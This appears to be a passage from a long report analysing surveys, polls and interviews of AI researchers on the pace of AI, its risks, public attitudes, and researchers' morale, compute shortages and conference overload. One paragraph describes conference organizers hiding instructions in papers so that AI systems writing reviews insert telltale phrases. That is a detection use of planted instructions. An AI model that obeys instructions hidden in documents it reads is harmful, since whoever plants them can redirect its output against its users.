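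Bao also asked scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks. The overall average was 2.29. Sceptics averaged 1.83 and the ambivalent group 2.29, but even the supportive group, which expected large benefits and small risks, averaged only 2.70, below the midpoint of 3. The same scientists tended to agree slightly (3.22) that regulating AI may significantly slow important scientific progress. Many seem to have accepted that protecting society means slower progress. The statement does make speed look irresponsible, though, and a version that set quick progress against unnecessary bureaucracy would surely have drawn more agreement.

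Bao collected the answers in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the preference for protection over speed predates the AI race that followed. The survey can't show whether that preference has since become stronger.

### What worries researchers most

The London team also asked, as an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted the first tenth of the answers into categories, which the team revised into a final list of 51. Each answer could count towards up to three categories, so the shares add up to about 137%. The table shows the most common worries and some others related to pace or to research itself.

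| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |
| State of AI research | 0.9% |

Existential risk comes sixteenth on the full list, though its rank depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The team treated malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use as four categories, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one. It also split fears about very advanced AI into existential risk, alignment and control, the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, and human disempowerment. Together these make up at most 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use alone, and the true total may be lower because some answers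 will have been counted twice. Karanam, who did most of the coding, grants in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. But Karanam is right that these fears were a small part of the whole, even at 10.4%.

Researchers can give a risk a sizeable probability without naming it as their main worry. A researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction this century, but is certain that criminals are using it to rob pensioners today, may well name the criminals if a survey asks for one worry. If all 3,718 people had reasoned this way, none would have named existential risk, even though each gave it a 10% chance. Another researcher might give extinction a 1% chance and name it anyway, because nothing else would be as bad. So the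 London result doesn't contradict the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they think it's a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities of extinction. They say this treats researchers as if they were especially good at predicting the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They have a point, since nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. But an open question about a single worry also loses information, because it doesn't show how likely people think the harm is or what else they fear nearly as much. The two surveys would be more useful if they had put both questions to the same people.

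Only about 60 people (1.6%) named speed as a worry, and one answer that O'Donovan and colleagues quote under this heading is about how quickly industry is putting AI into everything, not the pace of research. About 37 people had the opposite worry, that progress might stall. Yet four in ten objected to developing AI at top speed when the team raised the subject. Many researchers may think of speed as something that makes other problems worse, and name those problems instead. Or they may have a mild opinion about pace that they wouldn't have brought up themselves. If so, it would be wrong to picture 40% of the field as pushing hard to slow AI down.

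The answers give only hints about whether researchers enjoy their work. Around 85 people worried about losing skills, including one who feared becoming lazy by handing work to AI. About 33 worried about the state of AI research, for example that universities no longer lead it. These worries relate to the sense of competence and autonomy that makes research satisfying. But the question was about AI in general, so a researcher who had come to dislike the job could easily have named an unrelated concern, such as misinformation.

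### Researchers and the public

Researchers differ from the public mainly in how much good they expect from AI. In the London survey, fewer than 1% said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Pew Research Center (2025) found a similar gap in the United States, where 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit and 43% expected harm. Pew also found that 73% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. AI experts earn their living from AI, so some of this optimism may accurately reflect their own prospects.

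Researchers and the public are much closer on harms than on benefits. In the London survey, researchers' three most common concerns were misinformation (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%), and the British public chose the same three. Bao found the same pattern using a scale from 1 to 7. Scientists and the public gave similar ratings to the likelihood that AI will give some people too much power (5.2 and 5.1), but different ratings to the likelihood that it will strengthen the US economy (5.2 and 3.7). The public answered in 2020, two years before the scientists, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, three teams using different samples and questions all found the public much less hopeful than researchers.

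That may help explain why the public is keener to slow down, since people who expect little from AI would lose little from a delay. In an AP-NORC poll of US adults from October 2026, 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the "too fast" share at 63%, even though respondents could answer "not sure", as 16% did.

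This 64% should be compared with the 34% of researchers who told AI Impacts in December 2024 that they would prefer a slower pace, rather than with the four in ten from London, because people who say AI is developing too fast and people who would prefer a slower pace are both criticizing the present pace. The 30-point gap is too big to blame on wording alone, but the polls were almost two years apart, and AI advanced a great deal in that time, so researchers may have changed their minds since. The AP-NORC poll also covered one country, while the AI Impacts survey covered researchers around the world. To measure the gap properly, a pollster would have to ask both groups the same question in the same month.

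The public's wish for a slower pace also has conditions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

### Is AI a normal technology to the people who build it?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as "normal technology". They take the phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can govern it with familiar tools. If researchers hold this view, we would expect them to worry about criminals, careless users and lost jobs, and to list similar harms to the public. We would also expect some to be optimistic about AI without wanting it developed as fast as possible, just as many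 people are glad that cars exist and support speed limits.

But half of the respondents in the same survey thought AGI inevitable. That is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because most people would not call a machine that matches humans at most intellectual tasks a normal technology. Perhaps the respondents had a modest idea of AGI, or thought it so remote that it didn't affect their worries about the present. The most common worry, malicious use, is also poor evidence for the normal view, because people who expect superintelligence share it. And the team surveyed researchers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The survey therefore shows, at most, that many researchers saw AI as a normal technology in the summer of 2024.

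O'Donovan and colleagues also see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for how people use it. Researchers who hold this view have little reason to slow their own work, since they would rely on laws and policing to deal with misuse. Yet two thirds of the sample agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, which makes it harder for researchers to disclaim responsibility for the pace of development.

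The team's other explanation comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. He found that those who produced the technical knowledge were often less certain of it than people one step removed, who supported the programme and relied on the results without seeing how messy the tests were. People further away, including opponents, were also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough. It could explain why executives and investors sound surer about the future of AI than researchers, who see experiments fail.

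O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the idea, but they surveyed only researchers and have no matching answers from executives, investors or others one step removed. Much of their evidence is about disagreement between researchers, and a group can be divided over whether AGI will come even if everyone in it is certain. The quarter who took neither side on AGI are better evidence of doubt. On a question about which data companies may use to train AI, only 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public. That fits the far side of MacKenzie's trough, where outsiders are unsure, but it doesn't show that the people closest to AI are less certain than those one step away.

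The difference between researchers at companies and those at universities is also hard to interpret. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Some of them work closer to the newest systems than academics do, so a simple version of MacKenzie's idea would predict more doubt among them, but they also have more money at stake. Uncertainty doesn't lead to any particular view on pace, either. A researcher who isn't sure what AI will do next might want to go slowly for that reason, or might distrust the grand promises and the dire warnings equally and see no reason to change speed.

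## Small polls and interviews: what researchers say when asked in person

Both large surveys were conducted in 2024. When 103 AI researchers were asked directly in an October 2026 poll what should happen to the development of the most advanced systems, 55% wanted it to slow down or pause. That sample is too small to show that most researchers agree. There seems to be no published poll on whether AI researchers enjoy their work less than they used to.

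### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews, a news site that mainly covers online security, ran the poll online from October 1 to 9, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The participants had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. About 44% came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. The North American group was only 22 people, so the poll provides very little evidence about researchers at the companies around San Francisco.

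39.2% of respondents wanted frontier AI development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages fit 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102. The other 20 presumably include some who wanted faster progress and some who weren't sure.

Even if the participants were a random sample, the margin of error on the 39.2% would be about 9.5 points either way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. That is true of the people who answered, but the combined 55% has a range of 45% to 65% after allowing for sampling error, so the share among researchers in general could be below half. It is safer to conclude that more researchers wanted a slowdown or pause than wanted to keep the current pace, because the gap between those two groups is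 29 points, with a margin of about 16.

In December 2024, 34% of the AI Impacts sample wanted slower progress, 21 points lower than in the Cybernews poll. That difference is about twice what chance could easily produce, so researchers may have become much more reluctant over those two years. But Cybernews asked about frontier systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. A researcher who uses small models to read X-rays could support a slowdown at OpenAI without having to slow their own work.

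The timing may also have affected the result. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* points out that the poll came soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Researchers alarmed by this news may have been more willing to take part. If people who wanted a slowdown or pause were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 38%, close to the AI Impacts figure. Playtech gives no response rate to help judge how likely this is.

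Some participants in the poll, like some in the London survey, were optimistic about AI but wanted it to slow down. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. Even if all of that 29% wanted a slowdown or pause, about a quarter of all participants must have wanted one without expecting a bad outcome overall. When Cybernews asked about the biggest risk of the next ten years, 38% chose human misuse, 28% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20% chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

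The poll also asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. About 26% said this was already possible, and another 21% expected it within two years. These people expect AI to speed up its own development, so for them, keeping the current pace might require restraint. Some of the 26 people who chose to keep the current pace may therefore have wanted someone to prevent it from speeding up, while others may have been satisfied with how things were going.

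### Questions about conditions

A researcher who wants AI to slow down may want this only under certain conditions. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* offered options such as a pause by one country alone, only a global pause, a pause after mass unemployment, and a pause after a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Only about thirty readers of an online forum took part, so the answers don't represent AI researchers, but Cybernews could have learned more by offering its participants similar options.

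*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, calls for a survey asking researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns. The survey would prepare for a conditional pledge, in which researchers promise to stop work on making AI more capable if certain conditions are met. The pledge would test conviction much better than a question about the ideal pace, because signers would be offering to give up something themselves. It could also reach people who would join a general pause but see no point in stopping alone.

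Such a survey could easily draw an unrepresentative sample. When someone posted an earlier questionnaire for AI researchers, *‘AI Emergency Eject Criteria’ Survey*, one commenter worried that only people who already knew the arguments about AI risk would answer it. The commenter suggested asking participants whether they had known and accepted those arguments beforehand. That would help the team detect the bias, but it couldn't recover the opinions of people who didn't respond.

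### The missing question about enjoyment

The closest thing to a poll on enjoyment comes from mathematics. *New Survey* reports that in the survey for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, about 70% of 268 participants said they had become less likely to continue in mathematics since mid-July 2026, while 9% said they had become more likely to.

These answers are about careers, and people can love mathematics while doubting that anyone will pay them to do it. The question also measured only the direction of the change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 80% to 10%. AI researchers may have better job prospects than mathematicians, so the 70% is a poor guide to how they would answer.

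Impressions from conferences are even less precise. *Live from NeurIPS* describes widespread anxiety among the record 29,000 people at NeurIPS 2025, and a feeling of "enjoy it while it lasts". If that is accurate, many people there were still having fun but feared it would end. Their enjoyment of the present and their confidence in the future may have been diverging, and a single question about morale would not separate the two.

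Asking the same researchers every year how much they currently enjoy their work would be better than asking them once whether they enjoy it more or less than two years ago. People remember past feelings badly, and someone who is unhappy today may remember an earlier project as more fun than it was.

### Gao's conference polls

The AI researcher Leo Gao began polling people at conferences after an argument with friends about how unusual the San Francisco Bay Area is. On a walk along the bay in late 2024, Gao claimed that half the people at NeurIPS wouldn't know what AGI is. They agreed to settle it by asking people there, as Gao recounts in *My hobby*.

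Gao stopped people in the conference hall, asked for help settling a bet, and then asked if they knew what AGI stands for. Anyone who said yes had to give the full term. Of the 38 people who answered, 24 (63%) got it right. The wrong answers included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

Some readers doubted this and suspected that researchers who dismiss AGI as hype had brushed off the question. Gao replied that the people who said no had seemed confused, not dismissive. Gao excluded two people who said yes and then walked away, but counting both as correct would raise the share only to 65%.

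With 38 answers, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the result is only just consistent with Gao's original guess of half. But if 95% of attendees had known the term, the chance of 14 or more wrong answers in a random sample of that size would be less than one in a hundred million. Gao repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2025 with 115 people, which reduced the margin to about nine points.

The 2024 result suggests that debates about AGI take up much less of the field's attention than they seem to in San Francisco. Similarly, only 3% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named existential risk as their main worry. Gao's result also makes it even less clear what the London respondents meant when they called AGI inevitable.

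The mood is very different at The Curve, an annual gathering in Berkeley of a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, activists and others. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a friendly event with barely hidden "fear and dread bordering on panic". One laboratory employee compared the moment to December 2019, when few people had noticed the new coronavirus. Pariser warns that he saw only a small part of the event. The guests also come because they care about where AI is heading, so their dread isn't a good measure of how the average machine learning author feels.

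Yet the answers Gao got about danger were much like those from the AI Impacts survey. Gao asked 21 people at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The median was 10% and the mean 18.7%, compared with 10% and 18.3% in the December 2024 survey. The means match so closely partly by luck, since one person switching from 10% to 90% would have raised Gao's mean by almost four points. People also use "doom" differently, some for extinction and others for lesser disasters as well.

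The median is more informative, because it means at least 11 of the 21 people gave a probability of 10% or more. Paul Christiano's estimate of response bias would put the true share at only 20%. If that were the share at ICLR, a random sample of 21 would include 11 or more such people only about once in a thousand times. Gao's sample wasn't strictly random, and people may have reacted to the person asking. Still, the result is a small piece of evidence that AI Impacts didn't get its risk estimates just by attracting worried people.

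### The person asking the question

Gao always brought someone along to the interviews, and noticed "pretty big differences in enthusiasm" depending on who it was. Survey researchers call this an interviewer effect. A companion can make people more willing to stop and talk, but can't change whether they know an abbreviation. Answers to opinion questions, however, could change. A doctoral student might give a higher probability of doom to a well-known safety researcher than to a recruiter from a company about to launch a new model.

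To measure the effect, Gao would have needed to choose the companion at random for each interview and record who it was. Even then, 38 people would have been too few, because with two companions and about 19 interviews each, the share of correct answers could differ by as much as 30 points by chance.

A poll can also influence people when nobody is standing next to them. In *bending the curve*, the organizer of a pin-board poll at a conference admits putting pins at 8, 9 and 10 on one board to show attendees how to take part. The organizer had expected some people to choose lower numbers, but the only pin at 8 was the organizer's own. Attendees who saw the first three pins may have concluded that high answers were normal. Anonymous online forms avoid both problems, one advantage Cybernews had over Gao.

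### What long conversations revealed

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about the future of AI. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading conferences and the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked in academia, and 38 were doctoral students. Gates presented arguments about the dangers of advanced AI and asked what the researchers thought of them. Another person then did most of the labelling of the transcripts by theme.

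Many of the interviewees' opinions were unsettled. Nine people said at one point that very advanced AI would arrive and at another that it never would. Gates also asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At least 18 people called it valid at one point and invalid at another. A survey would have recorded only one answer from each of them. Nobody double-checked all the labels given to the answers, so a few of these contradictions may be labeling errors, but probably not most.

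Researchers who rejected the argument had different reasons. Some thought engineers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch dangerous systems before release. Others pointed out that people also fail to do what others want, or said that AI doesn't need perfect goals to be safe. Someone who relies on testing might want AI progress to slow if companies began to skip tests, while someone who expects ordinary engineering to solve the problem might see no reason for a slowdown.

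Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, the field of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but 30 of those who hadn't heard of it still called the argument valid at some point. So the people who couldn't tell Gao what AGI stands for may have been just as worried about powerful AI as those who could.

Gates originally asked researchers how they had come to their topic and what motivated them psychologically. This is close to asking whether they enjoy their work, but Gates dropped the question from the standard list after the early interviews, and only 22 people answered it. More researchers, 55, discussed whether they might work on alignment, and 13 of them were potentially interested. Those who weren't said, for example, that the problem wasn't theirs to address, that their skills and interests lay elsewhere, or that they were too far from the leading research to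 be a good fit. People can accept that AI is dangerous and still see their own project as unrelated to the danger, which gives them little reason to slow it down.

The interviews also changed some of the opinions they were meant to record. Five to six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had taken some new action at work. An hour with someone who takes AI risk seriously influences people much more than Gao's companions would. Gates was also less likely to raise alignment work with researchers who had dismissed the arguments, so the figure of 13 out of 55 probably overstates researchers' interest.

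The forecasts have quickly become outdated. Among Gates's interviewees who expected very advanced AI, only 32% mentioned a date within fifty years. By October 2026, 22% of the Cybernews participants thought AGI already existed. The two groups used different definitions, but few of Gates's interviewees probably thought about pace the way researchers do now.

### How much a small sample can establish

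Small samples are good at discovering that a view exists. If 5% of researchers hold it, the chance that at least one of 97 randomly chosen interviewees does is

1 − 0.95⁹⁷ ≈ 99.3%

With 21 people, the chance falls to 66%. Small samples are much worse at showing how common a view is. If five of the 97 expressed it, the true share could be from about 2% to 12%, and that range doesn't account for who agreed to talk or how the interviewer steered the conversation.

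Interviews would be a sensible first step in studying how much researchers enjoy their work. If a tenth of the field shares a complaint, interviews with 20 randomly chosen researchers would have an 88% chance of including at least one person who has it, as long as the interviewer let people bring it up. Measuring how common the complaint is to within two percentage points would require about 860 answers from a random sample.

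## University researchers after ChatGPT: lost problems, scarce computing power and a changed job market

Before large language models, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) mostly treated language as a set of separate tasks, with different groups building systems to translate sentences, summarize articles, or tell whether a film review was positive or negative. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt many of these tasks from a few lines of instructions. In November 2022 ChatGPT made this kind of model available to the public, and within days people at a leading NLP conference were asking each other what they could still work on.

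Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers. Several described losing research problems, control over their work or confidence in their careers. None called for slower progress in the published interviews, but the magazine edited them and may not have asked about it.

### Four researchers before and after

Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on topics from his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes having a "career-existential crisis". ChatGPT shocked him less because he had already been through this. He later did more public work, including testifying before the US Congress, and he acknowledges that tenure helped.

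At the end of 2022, Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and had largely let its researchers choose their own projects. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, her manager told her that the company had fired some of the research team and that the rest would either train large models from scratch or teach existing ones to follow instructions. He advised her to pick one if she wanted to stay. She disliked the change, but her work on an open version of ChatGPT later helped her raise money for her own company.

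Julian Michael had started to lose interest years earlier, when he was a doctoral student. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that beat earlier systems on many benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare them. Many people abandoned their projects, and researchers turned to making models bigger until they mastered the next benchmark. Michael didn't find this inherently interesting. He later led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers' beliefs, and now works on AI alignment.

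Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, was excited by GPT-3. She estimated that about two thirds of its commonsense knowledge was good, compared with almost none of GPT-2's. In late 2023 she showed that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. Some people reacted so emotionally, she said, that it was "as if I'd hurt their baby". She thought pointing out such flaws was important but didn't want it to be all she did, so she has been turning to other problems.

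Others also found the change exciting. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave GPT-3 logic questions to prove it was a party trick, and had to admit to his research group that it was much more than that. Thomas McCoy of Yale says researchers can now run experiments on questions that linguists used to debate as philosophy. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India became interested in making models understand local culture after seeing that a maths problem about key lime pie makes little sense to most people in India, even in perfect Hindi.

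Doctoral students had more to lose, because many had built a dissertation around a single problem. Callison-Burch says some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student at Pennsylvania, knew nobody who quit, but saw some "quiet quitting" as people dragged their feet or became cynical.

These accounts come from people who chose to speak to a magazine that was looking for a story about upheaval. A researcher whose work went on much as before would have had little to contribute. Many interviewees were also recalling events from several years earlier, when they didn't yet know how far language models would advance.

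### Earlier upheavals

Some of these complaints are older than ChatGPT. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Participants described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper introduces a new method, researchers rush to apply it to one task after another. This "exploit" phase produces quick results that colleagues tend to look down on. When the easy applications run out, researchers enter an "explore" phase, studying the method's flaws and trying less obvious ideas until someone finds the next method. They may well enjoy the second phase more, so the results of a morale survey could depend on when it took place.

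The field had also gone through a bigger change in the 1990s, when statistical methods replaced systems of handwritten rules and benchmarks became the normal way to measure progress. Some older participants missed the time before benchmarks, when the US defence research agency DARPA funded them without demanding measurable results. Others were glad of the change, because benchmarks had brought people together and exposed elegant ideas that didn't work. Some of the unhappiness after ChatGPT could therefore be the kind that arises whenever a new method makes old skills less valuable.

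But the latest change has been faster than earlier ones. According to one participant, researchers spent about 20 years improving systems that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Models now master many new benchmarks within a few years or even months. A problem that lasts only a few months can't support a doctorate, let alone most of a career. The field also relies on fewer methods than before. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the main NLP archive cited the BERT paper, more than had cited any other paper in a single year.

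Gururaja and colleagues found that participants largely agreed that the field rewards beating benchmarks, working faster and faster, and doing "the easiest thing rather than the most fulfilling". Most were frustrated with the results. This is unusually direct evidence about whether researchers enjoy their work, but everyone interviewed had at least three publications and had succeeded in the field. The interviews left out people who had quit in disgust and most beginners, so they may understate how unhappy people were.

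The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues gives a rough idea of the mood just before ChatGPT. 74% of respondents thought private firms had too much influence on the field, and 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next decade. So resentment of the companies' power can't be only a reaction to ChatGPT. Half the respondents thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of grammar, which large language models don't use.

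In the same survey, 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, meaning that funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. Spending on language models has since grown sharply, though the ten years don't end until 2032. A few respondents had suggested that a winter might come because NLP would stop being distinct from the rest of AI. Dugan saw something closer to this at a conference in December 2023, where almost everyone seemed to be prompting or evaluating language models. He thought there were more people than good research ideas, and that the field no longer felt like NLP.

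### The gap in computing power

Around 2013, an AI researcher with a good desktop computer and an internet connection could compete with the best in the world. Ten years later this was no longer true, as Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) explain in *Choose Your Weapon: Survival Strategies for Depressed AI Academics*. The two, who study AI for video games, compare a professor whose topic attracts a company such as OpenAI to the owner of a small-town shop when Walmart opens next door.

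One of their examples is an OpenAI system that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft. OpenAI trained it for nine days on 720 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run's 155,520 GPU-hours (720 × 24 × 9) would cost about $311,000. A professor with a generous $50,000 for cloud computing could pay for about a day and a half of it. Most experiments also fail the first time, so a successful run may follow months of unreported runs.

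More money wouldn't fully close the gap. A doctoral student needs several papers as first author to get a job, while a large project may take a whole team years and produce only one paper, with one first author. Large projects also need software engineers, whose work universities don't usually count as research.

Togelius and Yannakakis suggest various ways to cope, nearly all with a drawback.

| Strategy | Drawback |
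|---|---|
| Give up on influential work and study small technical questions | Few people became researchers to do this |
| Test ideas on toy problems | Toy problems attract less attention, and language is hard to scale down |
| Adapt models that companies have released | The models may work badly on unfamiliar data |
| Study how existing models work, or how to break them | A researcher may prefer to build things |
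| Build small models that run on cheap devices | Small models can do less |
| Work in a niche that companies ignore | Leading conferences may not be interested |
| Do research that would embarrass a company | It best suits people with a secure job or nothing to lose |
| Start a company | Investors want a product within about two years |
| Collaborate with a big company or join one | The company may not allow publication |

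Many of these strategies would let a researcher keep working and even do important work. But most require choosing a problem because it is affordable or because no company wants it, rather than out of curiosity. The niche strategy worked for Togelius and Yannakakis, who helped found a research area about 15 years ago that has since become important. But both have tenure, as they point out, and a doctoral student can't wait 15 years for a niche to become important.

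Their essay also shows that researchers can be unhappy without wanting slower progress. Togelius and Yannakakis write that they wouldn't want to stop AI development even if they could. They want more people to be able to take part in it.

In 2024 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released OLMo, a fully open language model, so outsiders could study how its developers had trained it. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta Magazine that the barrier to entry had become both lower and higher. Researchers can learn a lot by questioning a model without knowing much about its design, but experimenting with the design itself takes enormous computing power. Even participants from large technology companies told Gururaja and colleagues that they felt short of computing power, so moving to industry doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

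### Why doctoral students felt betrayed

At NeurIPS in December 2024, Kyunghyun Cho noticed how anxious and frustrated many senior doctoral students and postdocs were about finding jobs. Cho is a professor who also works at Prescient Design, which uses machine learning to develop antibodies. His essay *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS’24* (2024) traces the problem to the early 2010s, when a handful of laboratories were seriously studying neural networks and universities barely taught them. Companies that expected a revolution competed for the few graduates. They paid two to five times as much as universities and let them choose their research topics and publish the results.

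Students noticed, and applications to doctoral programmes rose sharply. By 2016 many professors had switched to neural networks and were taking on large numbers of students. But the jobs existed because companies were preparing for a revolution that hadn't happened yet. In Cho's words, it "had to be in five years every year". Once large language models became products, companies no longer needed to prepare for it in the same way.

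A product requires steady, incremental improvements that follow a standard process, whereas doctoral programmes train people to have a new idea, test it, publish it and move on. Products also bring in revenue, so managers began to expect researchers to help earn it and left only a few free to explore. Universities had also begun teaching undergraduates and master's students to train and deploy large models. Companies could hire these students instead of PhDs, and Cho adds that they tend to have smaller egos.

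A doctorate takes about five years, so the students who had enrolled for the old jobs were graduating just as those jobs became scarce. Economists call this kind of mismatch a cobweb cycle. People choose their training based on the current job market, which has changed by the time they finish. The cycle can correct itself as fewer students enrol, but that doesn't help students already in their final year.

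Cho's explanation is plausible, but he gives no hiring figures, and he based it on conversations with students, some of whom he supervised. If he's right, the share of AI research jobs that require a doctorate should have fallen, especially for people who don't work on language models. He mentions exceptions, including his own company, which was still hiring people with doctorates in other areas of machine learning. He ends by apologizing for unintentionally contributing to the problem and says he can't think of a way to help.

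These students would have had better job prospects if companies had still been waiting for the revolution. Slower progress might therefore have helped them, but Cho doesn't report that any of them wanted it.

Some people at that conference were unhappy for reasons a better job wouldn't have fixed. *The nihilism of NeurIPS* is by someone who had planned to spend a doctorate on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Then OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve them. The writer felt left behind, but couldn't envy the top professors or the people who had built such models, expecting AI to soon make their abilities useless too. The writer still expected to feel a rush when an experiment worked, despite no longer believing that the work mattered.

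### More papers than researchers can judge

NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) puts the 2026 figure at around 40,000, up from around 20,000 the year before. Depending on the count, submissions either grew by 42% in a year or roughly doubled. For ICML in 2026, *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* gives more than 33,000 submissions, while RIKEN AIP (2026), a Japanese research centre, gives 23,918. The higher figures for both conferences may include papers that authors withdrew or organizers rejected before review.

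It would be natural to assume that the same people are simply writing more papers. To test this, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so that

number of papers = number of authors × average papers per author

They found that a rise in the number of authors accounted for almost all the growth in computer science papers between 2010 and 2025. For submissions to the ICLR conference, it accounted for 101.4% of the growth since 2017. The figure exceeds 100% because the average number of papers per author fell slightly.

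Established researchers, those who published in both 2021 and 2025, increased their output, but the many newcomers, who write fewer papers each, cancelled this out in the average. An experienced researcher could therefore be right to feel that colleagues are producing more than they used to. The data also end before 2026, by which time AI systems had made papers much easier to produce.

The growth in authors creates a shortage of reviewers, because beginners can write papers before they have the experience to judge other people's. ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on its reviewing committee. For 2027, it therefore limited authors who have never published at a major conference to one submission without a qualified reviewer among its authors. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this rule and found that it would save only about 4% of reviewing time. In the simulation,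 the newest authors made up about 29% of all authors but led 76% of the papers the rule blocked. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a rule for people without earlier publications will affect newcomers most.

The 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS would have taken about 184,000 hours to review, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. Researchers can't spend that time on their own work. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026) is an account by a volunteer who supervised the reviewing of 16 papers, had to use working hours and weekends, and found it hard.

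Some reviewers use AI to write their reviews. To detect this, the ICML organizers hid instructions in the papers they sent out that told AI systems to include telltale phrases in their reviews. They rejected about 500 papers whose authors had used AI for reviewing despite being assigned to a policy that banned it. At another AI conference in 2025, AI probably wrote 21% of the reviews, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*.

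Having more rivals also makes it more likely that someone else will publish the same idea first, which researchers call being scooped. Suppose each paper submitted to a conference has a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing a particular student's main result. With n submissions, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ

This gives 17% for 2021, when there were 9,122 submissions, and 46% for 2026, when there were 30,709. The real increase is probably smaller, because a bigger field also studies more topics. But people interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said the risk had grown, particularly for the obvious applications of a new method that beginners often start with.

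The acceptance rate at NeurIPS hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, going from 25.8% (RIKEN AIP, 2024) to 24.5% (RIKEN AIP, 2025). But submissions grew, so the number of accepted papers rose from about 4,040 to 5,290, and authors now compete with more papers for readers.

Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021 the NeurIPS organizers had two committees review the same sample of papers, and the second committee rejected about half of those the first had accepted. The latest surge may be making this problem worse, though it didn't create it, since both experiments came earlier. Raffel worries that acceptance will no longer indicate which papers are likely to matter.

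### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

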